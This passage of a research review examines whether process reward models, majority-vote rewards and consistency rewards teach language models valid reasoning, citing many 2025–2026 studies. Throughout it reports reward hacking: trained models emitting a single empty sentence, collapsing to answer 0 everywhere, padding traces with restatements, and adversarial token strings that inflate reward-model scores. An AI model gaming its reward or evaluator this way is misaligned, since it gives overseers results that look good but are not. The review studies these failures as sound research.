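| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models largely ignored rewording, as they should, but reacted unevenly to corrupted logic. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork's model reliably penalises mismatched questions but is weak at detecting invented assumptions, while Qwen's model misses the mismatches and catches many of the assumptions. The average scores support the contrast on assumptions but not the one on mismatched questions, where Qwen's score fell further than Skywork's. So it is unclear which model is worse at noticing a mismatch, but an average drop of 0.2 or 0.3 is small when the solution answers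 a different problem.

Skywork's weak reaction to invented assumptions may be partly reasonable. In the published example, the altered step adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". If no later step uses this assumption, the conclusion still follows and the chance of a right answer is unchanged. A model that predicts whether the final answer will be right therefore need not lower its score, though a model that looks for the first wrong step should mark this one as wrong.

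Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. The rewording test does little to support this, because the reworded solutions were also fluent. It shows that the scores don't depend much on word choice. Showing that they depend on fluency would require testing valid solutions that read badly.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, come closer to doing this. They tested five open process reward models on 4,687 traces, about half of them with a deliberate error, and made changes that should not affect whether a trace is correct. Adding words such as "clearly" had hardly any effect. Reordering steps without breaking their dependencies weakened the link between score and correctness for Skywork's model and the older Math-Shepherd. Adding steps that restated earlier ones raised the score of Qwen's model by more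 than 10% in 47.6% of traces.

Padding can work when a trace's score is the average of its step scores. If k steps average r and someone adds m restatements that average s, the score changes by

m/(k + m) × (s − r).

If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.6, adding five restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.7. Under the minimum rule, which uses the lowest step score as the solution's score, extra steps can't raise the score unless they also change how the model scores the original ones.

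Even before any changes, the correlation between score and correctness was only 0.10 to 0.43 across the five models. The models might have rightly penalised bad steps behind right answers, which would lower the correlation because Shihab and colleagues measured correctness by the final answer. But they made the errors by corrupting correct traces so that the answer changed, which makes this explanation less likely.

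### Training a model on the score alone

Reward hacking is a harder test of a reward model. Tiwari and colleagues searched automatically for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and found some that worked on new problems against the smallest Skywork model. The attack mostly failed against the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and failed completely against Qwen's. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to the minimum rule, under which raising one step's score doesn't help if another step's score stays low.

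They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2024 AIME problems, using GRPO with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two training runs failed in different ways.

With the smallest Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or roughly one problem in 30. To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after the rewording. The share of the gain that depended on style was therefore

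(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%.

The other 57% survived the rewording, but it doesn't reflect better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that rewording hardly matters. Training may have produced phrases that the reward model scores too highly and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. Model size could also explain the difference, because the earlier test used the larger Skywork model.

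With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. The minimum rule had resisted the token search but did not help here, because a trace without any mathematics has no wrong step.

This second failure is weak evidence about whether the reward model can check logic, because even a perfect checker of individual steps would find nothing false in that sentence. The problem is that training rewarded the absence of errors without requiring an answer. Training on agreement alone can collapse in a similar way, with the model giving the same empty answer to every question.

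The choice of problems also limits the experiment, because a model this small can solve almost no AIME problems and even a good reward would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same size with Qwen's reward model and with an improved version of it. Accuracy on AIME was 0% with both, but accuracy on grade-school problems was 42.5% with the improved version and 31.2% with the original. The low accuracy in Tiwari's experiment is therefore unsurprising, and the more serious finding is that the reward still rose to near its maximum.

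### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some newer reward models assess each step in writing before giving a verdict. Agrawal and colleagues compare two of these, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, with Qwen's model on PRMBench, a test of whether reward models can tell right steps from wrong ones. The table also includes GPT-4o as a judge and PRISM, Agrawal's improved version of Qwen's model, which gives only scores.

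| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 95% | 31% | 63% |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 83% | 51% | 67% |
| GenPRM 7B | 52% | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% | 71% |
| PRISM 7B | 87% | 53% | 70% |

The models that write out their reasoning caught more wrong steps, but they also rejected more right ones. GenPRM is much stricter than Qwen's model but no better on the average of the two rates.

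Strictness does have value when a reward model chooses among many samples. Suppose that a share p of the samples are right, and that the reward model accepts all of these and also a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, the chance that an accepted sample is right approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If 20% of samples are right and a reward model accepts all of them along with half of the wrong ones, about 33% of the accepted samples are right, however many samples are drawn. If a model rejects some right samples but accepts no wrong ones, every accepted sample is right, and it only takes more samples to find one.

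Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. PRISM learns from pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong. In most of its roughly 220,000 pairs, the "wrong" step is a later step from the same solution, labelled wrong because it comes too early. Such a step may be true and may even follow from the question. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, it lacks coherence rather than validity, so PRISM is partly trained to value coherence, which critics say reward models already overvalue. PRISM still caught more of the wrong steps in PRMBench.

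Having a judge write out its assessment doesn't reliably prevent a model from gaming the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference. In one training run, the model ended up producing only short, empty openings, which the judge kept accepting as correct. Many open models often made the same mistake when used as judges, and asking them to reason first did not consistently help. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 made it far less often. Training a judge on examples of empty openings labelled as wrong nearly eliminated the problem.

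The best evidence for learned rewards comes from *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained 14-billion-parameter reward models on the results. The votes matched the researchers' labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Agreement among repeated checks was useful here, though the model can still make the same mistake each time.

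They used these reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table shows its average accuracy on six sets of problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Verifiable reward (comparison with the true answer) | 43.9% |
| Reward model that gives only verdicts | 44.1% |
| Reward model that explains its verdicts | 47.4% |

Training with the reward model that explains its verdicts raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 3.3% to 30.0%. Tiwari's policy had stayed near zero on the same competition. But Rahman and colleagues started from a larger model that specialised in mathematics, and they used the reward model's verdict on the whole solution. They also rewarded only solutions with exactly one boxed final answer, so an empty sentence received no reward. They still had to find and fix ways the policy exploited the reward model.

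The experiment shows that a learned reward can teach a model to get more answers right. It doesn't show that the steps became more valid, because the accuracy figures count only answers. The reward model that explained its verdicts was slightly worse at locating wrong steps on ProcessBench, scoring 65.7 against 67.5, even though it worked better as a reward.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn to check steps even when its only training signal is whether its verdict on the answer was right, because checking the steps carefully makes the verdict more accurate. This holds only if the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is correct. A solution like trace C has an invalid step but a correct answer, so a reward model that rejected it because of that step would lose its reward.

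### Is "fluency detector" a fair description?

The most direct test uses fluent solutions that have the right answer but contain a wrong step. A model that detected only fluency, or only right answers, would accept nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues took the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench and measured how often reward models located the error. The table shows each model's average rate across the four problem sets and the share of entirely sound olympiad-level solutions it accepted.

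| Reward model | Errors located behind right answers | Sound olympiad-level solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama process model | 9.7% | 51.9% |
| Skywork 7B | 27.8% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 53.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 58.1% | 78.8% |

The first two are process models that Xu and colleagues tested. Both missed most of the errors, and on the hardest problems they rejected around half of the sound solutions, so their scores there are weak evidence about whether they check logic. Even calling them fluency detectors may overstate their ability. Qwen's models located more than half of the errors in solutions with correct final answers, while accepting most sound solutions. Sensitivity to fluency alone can't explain that result, though Qwen's models still missed over 40% of the errors.

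General models that reason before they judge did better still. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, scored 87.9 overall on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the larger Qwen reward model. The reward models in these studies are open and mostly have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so their error rates should not be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. The better reward models do check logic, but only partially, and training against them rewards a policy for exploiting the errors they miss.

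## What happens when agreement is used as the training reward?

A learned reward model needs labelled examples and a second network. A *majority-vote reward* needs neither, because the model's own samples supply the target. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Sample several traces for a question from the current model.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every trace that ends in this answer and 0 to the others.
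4. Update the model so that the rewarded traces become more likely.

An agreement reward works like a verifiable reward, except that it compares each answer with the model's most common answer instead of a reference answer. Training recomputes the most common answer in every round, so the target can change as the model changes.

Suppose a model answers the pens problem 16 times, producing trace B nine times and trace A seven times. The wrong answer of 48 pounds wins the vote, and the update makes the misreading more likely and the correct derivation less likely. If the samples are all copies of A or C, they all end in the answer 16 and get the same reward. Each trace's reward then equals the group's average, so GRPO changes nothing.

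### Sharpening

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards lead to *sharpening*, the concentration of a model's probability on answers it already favoured. They start from a common training objective, which is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here r(y) is the reward for trace y, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of the round, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the weight of that penalty. If the votes stayed fixed and training ran until it reached the best possible model, the probability of each trace would be

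π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Since r(y) is either 1 or 0, this multiplies the probability of every trace with the majority answer by e^(1/β) before the rescaling and leaves the others alone. If the majority answer has a total probability of p before the round and p′ after it, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Each idealised round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. The table starts from the earlier example in which a wrong answer has a 45% chance and the right one 40%.

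| | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| After round 1 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| After round 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| After round 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

A right answer that started with 45% would have risen in the same way. The formula has no term for correctness.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid. Training multiplies the probability of every trace with the majority answer by the same factor, so the proportions among those traces stay the same. If half of the traces that reach 16 pounds are copies of A and half are copies of C, that is still true when the model answers 16 every time. In this idealised picture, training can produce perfect agreement without making a larger share of those derivations valid.

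He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training drive the probability of the majority answer to 1, provided the same answer wins every vote. Beyond that condition, their main statement of the theorem requires only that the answer's probability rise in each round, which is not enough. For example, a probability that goes from 45% to 50%, 52.5%, 53.75% and so on rises every time but never passes 55%. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the idealised result.

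The stated speed also assumes the idealised update. If every update covers the whole distance, the probability not yet on the majority answer is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. With β = 1, that is a 63% reduction per round, which falls to about 6% if each update covers only a tenth of the distance. The gains also compound only if each round's penalty is measured from the latest version of the model. If it were always measured from the original model, the best possible result would stay at 69%. In practice β is often very small, such as 0.001, so the penalty hardly restrains training and the size of the update steps matters far more.

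To check the assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used only eight samples per vote. With so few, an answer with a 40% chance will often get more votes than one with a 45% chance, and chance in the early rounds can determine which of them becomes the model's usual answer.

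### Early gains and later collapse

In experiments, a model's accuracy on its training questions rises, but often falls later. Sharpening alone cannot explain the fall, because it would move accuracy to the level of the model's original majority vote and keep it there.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the weight of the penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, performance collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

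They also tested rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. These failed in different ways.

| What the reward favours | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |
| Next-token probabilities far from uniform ("self-certainty") | Slow decline |
| High probability of the whole trace | Very short answers |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Repetitive text |

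The last two failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. A model can therefore raise this reward by writing less. If the reward is an average over tokens instead, the model can raise it by adding predictable words, and repeated words are among the most predictable.

The most direct evidence of sharpening comes from an experiment with one of the confidence rewards. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes per problem. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Because the experiment rewarded low uncertainty rather than agreement with a vote, its results support the theorem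 for voting only indirectly.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on three sets of maths problems and tested it on others. At its best, training on voted answers roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On two of the training sets, it matched the best result from training on true labels. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true labels continued to improve the model.

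After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because the reward depends only on agreement.

The sharpening theorem predicts that each question keeps its initial majority answer, so it doesn't describe collapse to one answer for every question. A model that started with different answers to different questions can only collapse this way if many of those majorities change, which breaks the assumption the theorem rests on. Sharpening can entrench a wrong answer to one question, but collapse also requires something that makes the model give one question's answer to other questions.

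### Right reasoning, then zero

The collapsed text can still contain correct reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, the model correctly calculates 68.4 grams. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction, it derives the correct formula. In both cases it then gives 0 as its final answer. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample gave the same answer, 0.

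These traces reason validly but give a wrong answer, the reverse of Trace C, which reaches a right answer by an invalid step. Santano's scanner is designed to detect this mismatch by comparing a trace's conclusion with its final answer. A vote can't detect it because only the final answers are counted. The two examples show that training can bring self-consistency to its maximum while making the model give answers that its reasoning doesn't support. They don't show how many of the model's traces still contained good reasoning.

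Voting also failed on most of the models that Rahman and colleagues tried. It improved a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions only at first and collapsed after 500 steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved substantially only after they trained it on reasoning traces. Training it on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical text increased the benefit of the traces but could not replace them.

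In one study, OpenAI's o3 judged whether models' reasoning traces supported their answers. The models whose traces more often supported their answers learned more from weak rewards. This suggests that voting can build on sound reasoning a model already has, but is a poor way to create it. The evidence is partly correlational, because the training that improved the traces may have improved other abilities too.

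### Delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest is to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to find a good stopping point. Another remedy, which also prevented the collapse, was to store the original model's majority answers and use them as fixed labels. A model that answers 0 to everything is then rewarded only on questions whose stored answer is 0. Accuracy with fixed labels was comparable to the peak reached when the labels came from fresh votes by the model being trained.

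The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. This greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with true labels. The share of samples that gave the majority answer was enough to identify the easy problems, so this method needs no labels. It works by leaving out the problems on which the model's answers vary most, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

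Small training sets are safer for a different reason. He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps when training on 128 problems or fewer, but saw repeated collapses on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon reaches agreement on every question in a small set, after which all its samples earn the same reward and the updates stop. With a large set, the model's samples still disagree on some questions, so training keeps pushing it toward a single answer it can give to all of them.

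A model trained to agree with itself may stop improving too early. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With voting as the reward, agreement rose much faster than with true labels, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while true labels raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% figure exaggerates the value of labels, because the model was tested on the same problems whose answers it had trained on.

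Yang and colleagues respond by reducing the weight of any question for which the samples contain very few distinct answers. Together with a vote that takes the model's confidence into account, this raised accuracy to 23.5%. The method still rewards agreement and, like the vote itself, doesn't distinguish agreement on the right answer from agreement on a wrong one.

### Rewarding traces that settle early

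In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues try to use more of a reasoning trace than its final answer. They found that traces with correct answers reach those answers early and keep them, and they based a reward on this pattern, called CoVo for "consistency and volatility".

The method divides a trace into T points. At each point sᵢ, it calculates how far the model is from every answer a that any of the samples reached:

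d(sᵢ, a) = −(1/|a|) × Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | sᵢ, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and aⱼ is its token number j. The distance is small if the model would be likely to write that answer when stopped at that point. Two numbers then describe the trace:

- **Consistency (Con)**: the share of points at which the trace's own final answer is the nearest.
- **Volatility (Vol)**: the position of the last point at which a rival answer is nearer, divided by T.

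Suppose a trace has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and a rival is nearer at points 0, 1 and 4. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. If G traces share the same final answer, each of them gets the reward

(1/G) × √[ (Σ Conᵢ cos Volᵢ)² + (Σ Conᵢ sin Volᵢ)² ],

plus a bonus for less predictable steps, which is meant to keep the samples varied.

Because the formula divides by G, a more common answer doesn't get a higher reward. A minority answer can get a higher reward than the majority answer if its traces settle earlier, which is CoVo's main advance over voting. The consistency signal looks strong. On MMLU questions, it averaged 0.82 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, although Zhang and colleagues focused on questions where the samples disagreed.

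Despite its name, CoVo mostly rewards average consistency, and volatility has little effect. For a single trace, or a group of traces with equal volatility, the sine and cosine terms combine to 1 and the reward is simply Con, however late the traces settled. The reward falls only when the traces differ in volatility, and then only slightly. For example, two traces with a consistency of 0.8 and volatilities of 0.2 and 0.6 earn 0.784 instead of 0.8.

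The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The column for true labels uses the same learning algorithm as CoVo.

| Model | Before training | True labels | Majority vote | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.0% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

CoVo and voting both did about as well as true labels. Their scores differed by one or two problems out of 500, too few to show that either is better. CoVo may have more of an advantage in long training runs, since Zhang and colleagues report that its rewards stayed accurate more steadily than those from voting.

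CoVo uses the steps in a trace but does not check whether they are correct. Traces A and C belong to the same group and differ only in their bonus, while trace B has high consistency because of its early misreading. If every sample gives the same answer, there is no rival answer that could be nearer, so the formula sets consistency to 1. A model that answered 0 to every question would therefore get a perfect score on this part of the reward.

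### Why wrong votes can cancel

The sharpening argument covers one question at a time. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) object that a training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions, 256 in their runs, and applies the total to one shared set of weights. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own update, and the rest came from the other questions.

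A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question. It matters mainly if the errors from many questions push the weights in the same direction. To separate these cases, Wilson and colleagues split the total update from voting into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) × G_true + E.

G_true is the update that the true labels would have given. The number s measures *shrinkage*, which is how much of that update is missing from the voting update, and shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The harmful part is E, called *misdirection*, which is the part of the voting update at right angles to G_true.

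Suppose that each of 100 questions would contribute one unit to the correct update, all in the same direction, and that the vote is wrong on 30 of them. Each wrong vote adds one unit of error at right angles to the correct update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up like a random walk to about √30, or 5.5 units, compared with a correct update of 100 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 30 units. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, unrelated errors come to about 0.55% of the correct update, while shared errors still come to 30%.

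In the general case, misdirection in a very large batch approaches the following share of the correct update:

ε × (size of a typical error / size of a typical correct update) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong votes, ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g is the average alignment between their correct updates. When ρ_e is 0, misdirection disappears no matter how common the errors are.

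Real updates are not as well aligned as in the example. Even two updates from true labels, calculated on different halves of the questions, had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured three cosines between the halves: voting with true labels (X), true labels with true labels (Y), and voting with voting (Z). They estimated the cosine without sampling noise as

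X / √(YZ).

For Qwen3-4B-Base, voting agreed with true labels at 0.600, and true labels agreed with each other at 0.606. The corrected estimate was 0.999. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and 1 was within the margin of error for every model. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but sampling error can push the estimate above it.)

The voting errors were almost unrelated. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, their average cosine with one another was 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward. The correct updates for these questions had an average cosine of 0.0066, and even a shared direction this weak adds up over hundreds of questions. To a first approximation, the voting update from the whole batch still raised the chance of a right answer on 82% of the questions with wrong votes.

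The best test of the explanation varies the pattern of the errors while keeping their number constant. Wilson and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the shared-rule condition, they marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right.

| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Estimated cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
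| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Length alone | – | −0.415 |

At the same error rate, random mistakes left the update's direction intact, but length-based mistakes nearly destroyed it. With more length-based mistakes, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A learned reward model scored 0.982, significantly below 1, which fits the idea that the model favours the same features in answers to many questions.

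Rahman and colleagues provide some independent support. For a share of their training questions, they replaced the true answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science questions even at 70%, but Llama models deteriorated from 50%. The effect of wrong answers therefore depends on the model and the subject as well as on the number of errors.

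### How far the reply goes

Wilson and colleagues give the strongest defence of majority-vote rewards, and their comparison of random and length-based errors is convincing, but their finding for voting itself has some limits. For one of the Llama models, the margin of error extends down to a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees. They also measured updates only on questions where the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer (164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base). On a question the model always gets wrong, true labels produce no update, but voting can still reward a popular wrong answer. The estimates leave out these errors, which might also cancel.

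The training results were more mixed. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| What they measured | Majority-vote reward | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | +2.6 | +9.9 |

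Using the majority vote as the reward produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. As sharpening predicts, the model mostly learned to give on its first try the answer it already gave most often.

Besides sharpening the model's answers, training also corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. By step 20, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the right majorities had become wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from the training problems that helped here. Part of the improvement could come from better formatting or other general habits, since Qwen models can improve even when the reward has nothing to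 do with correctness.

He and colleagues also found that training on some questions can change a model's answers to others. They trained their model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two sets of competition problems. With so few right labels, the improvement can't have come from learning the answers. In a smaller test, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. However, those two were unusually easy to correct, since they had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment on 25 problems.

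The two accounts mostly describe different conditions. When a model trains on one problem at a time, no other questions can offset a wrong vote, and sharpening takes over. In a large and varied batch, unrelated errors largely cancel, leaving the direction the questions share. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that shared direction began to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 questions per step, which may have left their runs more exposed to errors, although they trained a different model.

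Even if errors cancel at each step, the result after hundreds of steps may still be poor. Wilson and colleagues found that, over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. True labels kept their advantage when the batch was doubled to 512 questions, so noise within each step can't be the only cause of the gap. Their runs ended after 20 steps, long before the collapses at 400 to 1,000 steps in the other studies.

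The collapse to a single answer fits their criterion well. Wrong votes for different answers to different questions may push the weights in unrelated directions, but votes for 0 on every question all push them towards answering 0. Once a model starts to favour the same answer everywhere, its errors could reinforce each other instead of cancelling. This explanation combines the two accounts, but testing it would require measuring how closely the errors align throughout a run that collapses.

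Fixed labels may be more stable partly because a model can't change them by drifting towards one answer. But they may also weaken each update. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model produced far less of the correct update than fresh votes, even though they were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss in final accuracy, perhaps because their runs were much longer and had time to make up for smaller steps.

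The cosine of 1 means that agreement can sometimes replace an answer key. But an answer key doesn't check the reasoning steps, so voting wouldn't check them either, even if it reproduced the true-label update exactly.

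## Can training reward logical validity itself?

Votes and answer keys don't check the reasoning steps, so several groups have added a reward for the steps. The loosest of these rewards check only that the reasoning trace supports the answer, while the strictest require a program to prove the conclusion.

### Does the answer match the trace?

Training on answers alone can make a model's answers less consistent with its reasoning traces. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination. Its accuracy rose, but so did the share of its responses containing logical fallacies, from 7% to 31%. Typically, the final answer was different from the option that the trace supported.

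The remedy adds a second model of the same size, with no special legal or medical training. This second model lists the options accepted in the trace and compares them with the final answer. The model under training loses reward if the two differ or if the trace contains no clear verdicts, but it still gets a reward for right answers.

Lin and colleagues report average gains across law and medicine of 16.5 percentage points in consistency and 7.5 points in accuracy over training on answers alone. Their accuracy figure counts only answers that are both right and consistent with the reasoning trace, a share that rose from 51.4% to 58.9%. The share of right answers, consistent or not, rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%, and in law it fell by 2 points. The table breaks down the 2,114 legal test questions.

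| Answers to legal questions | Trained on answers alone | CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 951 | 1,150 |
| Consistent and wrong | 513 | 840 |
| Inconsistent and right | 285 | 42 |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 365 | 82 |

CLARITY raised the number of consistent answers by 526, but wrong answers made up 327 of that increase, so the share of consistent answers that were right fell from 65% to 58%. Consistency still helps readers somewhat, because they can at least look for the mistake in a trace that argues for the answer given.

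*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images and text. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 label traces as consistent or inconsistent with their answers, then trained a small classifier on about 90,000 examples. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that the trace supports the answer. They told GPT-5 only to compare the trace's conclusion with the final answer, although they describe this as a test of entailment. The classifier had no labels for the steps in between.

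On MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, the share of answers that were consistent and right rose by 6.4 points, while the share that were consistent and wrong rose by 23.6. About 23% of consistent answers were right before training and 22% after. The result was better on a set of visual puzzles, where consistent right answers rose by 11.0 points and consistent wrong ones by 1.7. Overall accuracy on the puzzles rose by only about 1 point, so most of the 11-point gain came from right answers whose traces had previously failed to support them. The smallest model Cao and colleagues trained improved its accuracy on the same puzzles from 51% to 63%, but nearly all of its answers remained inconsistent, so greater consistency can't explain the gain.

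A model can earn a reward for agreement between its trace and its answer without reasoning validly. Traces B, C and D would earn the full reward, just as they would pass Santano's scanner. A model could also earn it by leaving out the argument and stating the same answer in the trace and the final response.

Lin and colleagues saw something close to this. Their training normally begins with a short stage that rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time. When they skipped this stage, the traces became much shorter and more superficial. The traces also became simpler when they replaced the usual judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which caught only 40% of inconsistencies, compared with 94% for the usual judge.

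Cao and colleagues found that putting too much weight on agreement can reduce accuracy. When they simply added the agreement reward to the answer reward, inconsistency fell to about 0.5% on two benchmarks, but accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than CORA's on all five benchmarks. They suggest that late in training, a model's samples for one question are often all right or all wrong, so differences in agreement determine the update. CORA therefore compares each reward with its own group average before combining them.

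A stricter test returns the trace to the model with the answer options reordered. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) grants a high bonus only if the model chooses the right answer both times. A trace that contains only "option B" would fail, because B now labels a different answer. Trace C would pass, because 12 + 4 leads to 16 regardless of how the options are ordered.

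### Matching a reference solution

Another approach rewards the intermediate results. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, the same small model and grade-school problems that Samineni and colleagues used. Their process reward is the share of a trace's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the trace has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They combined it with the usual outcome reward for the final answer:

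R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome.

The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test questions and, for four of the models, the share of valid traces on a sample of 45 questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
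| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward alone gave the best accuracy, 10 points above the outcome reward. But in the paper's own results, only 22% of the process-only traces were valid, the lowest share of the four, which contradicts the abstract's claim that this reward also gave more valid traces. The process-only traces also had the most surplus steps, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them.

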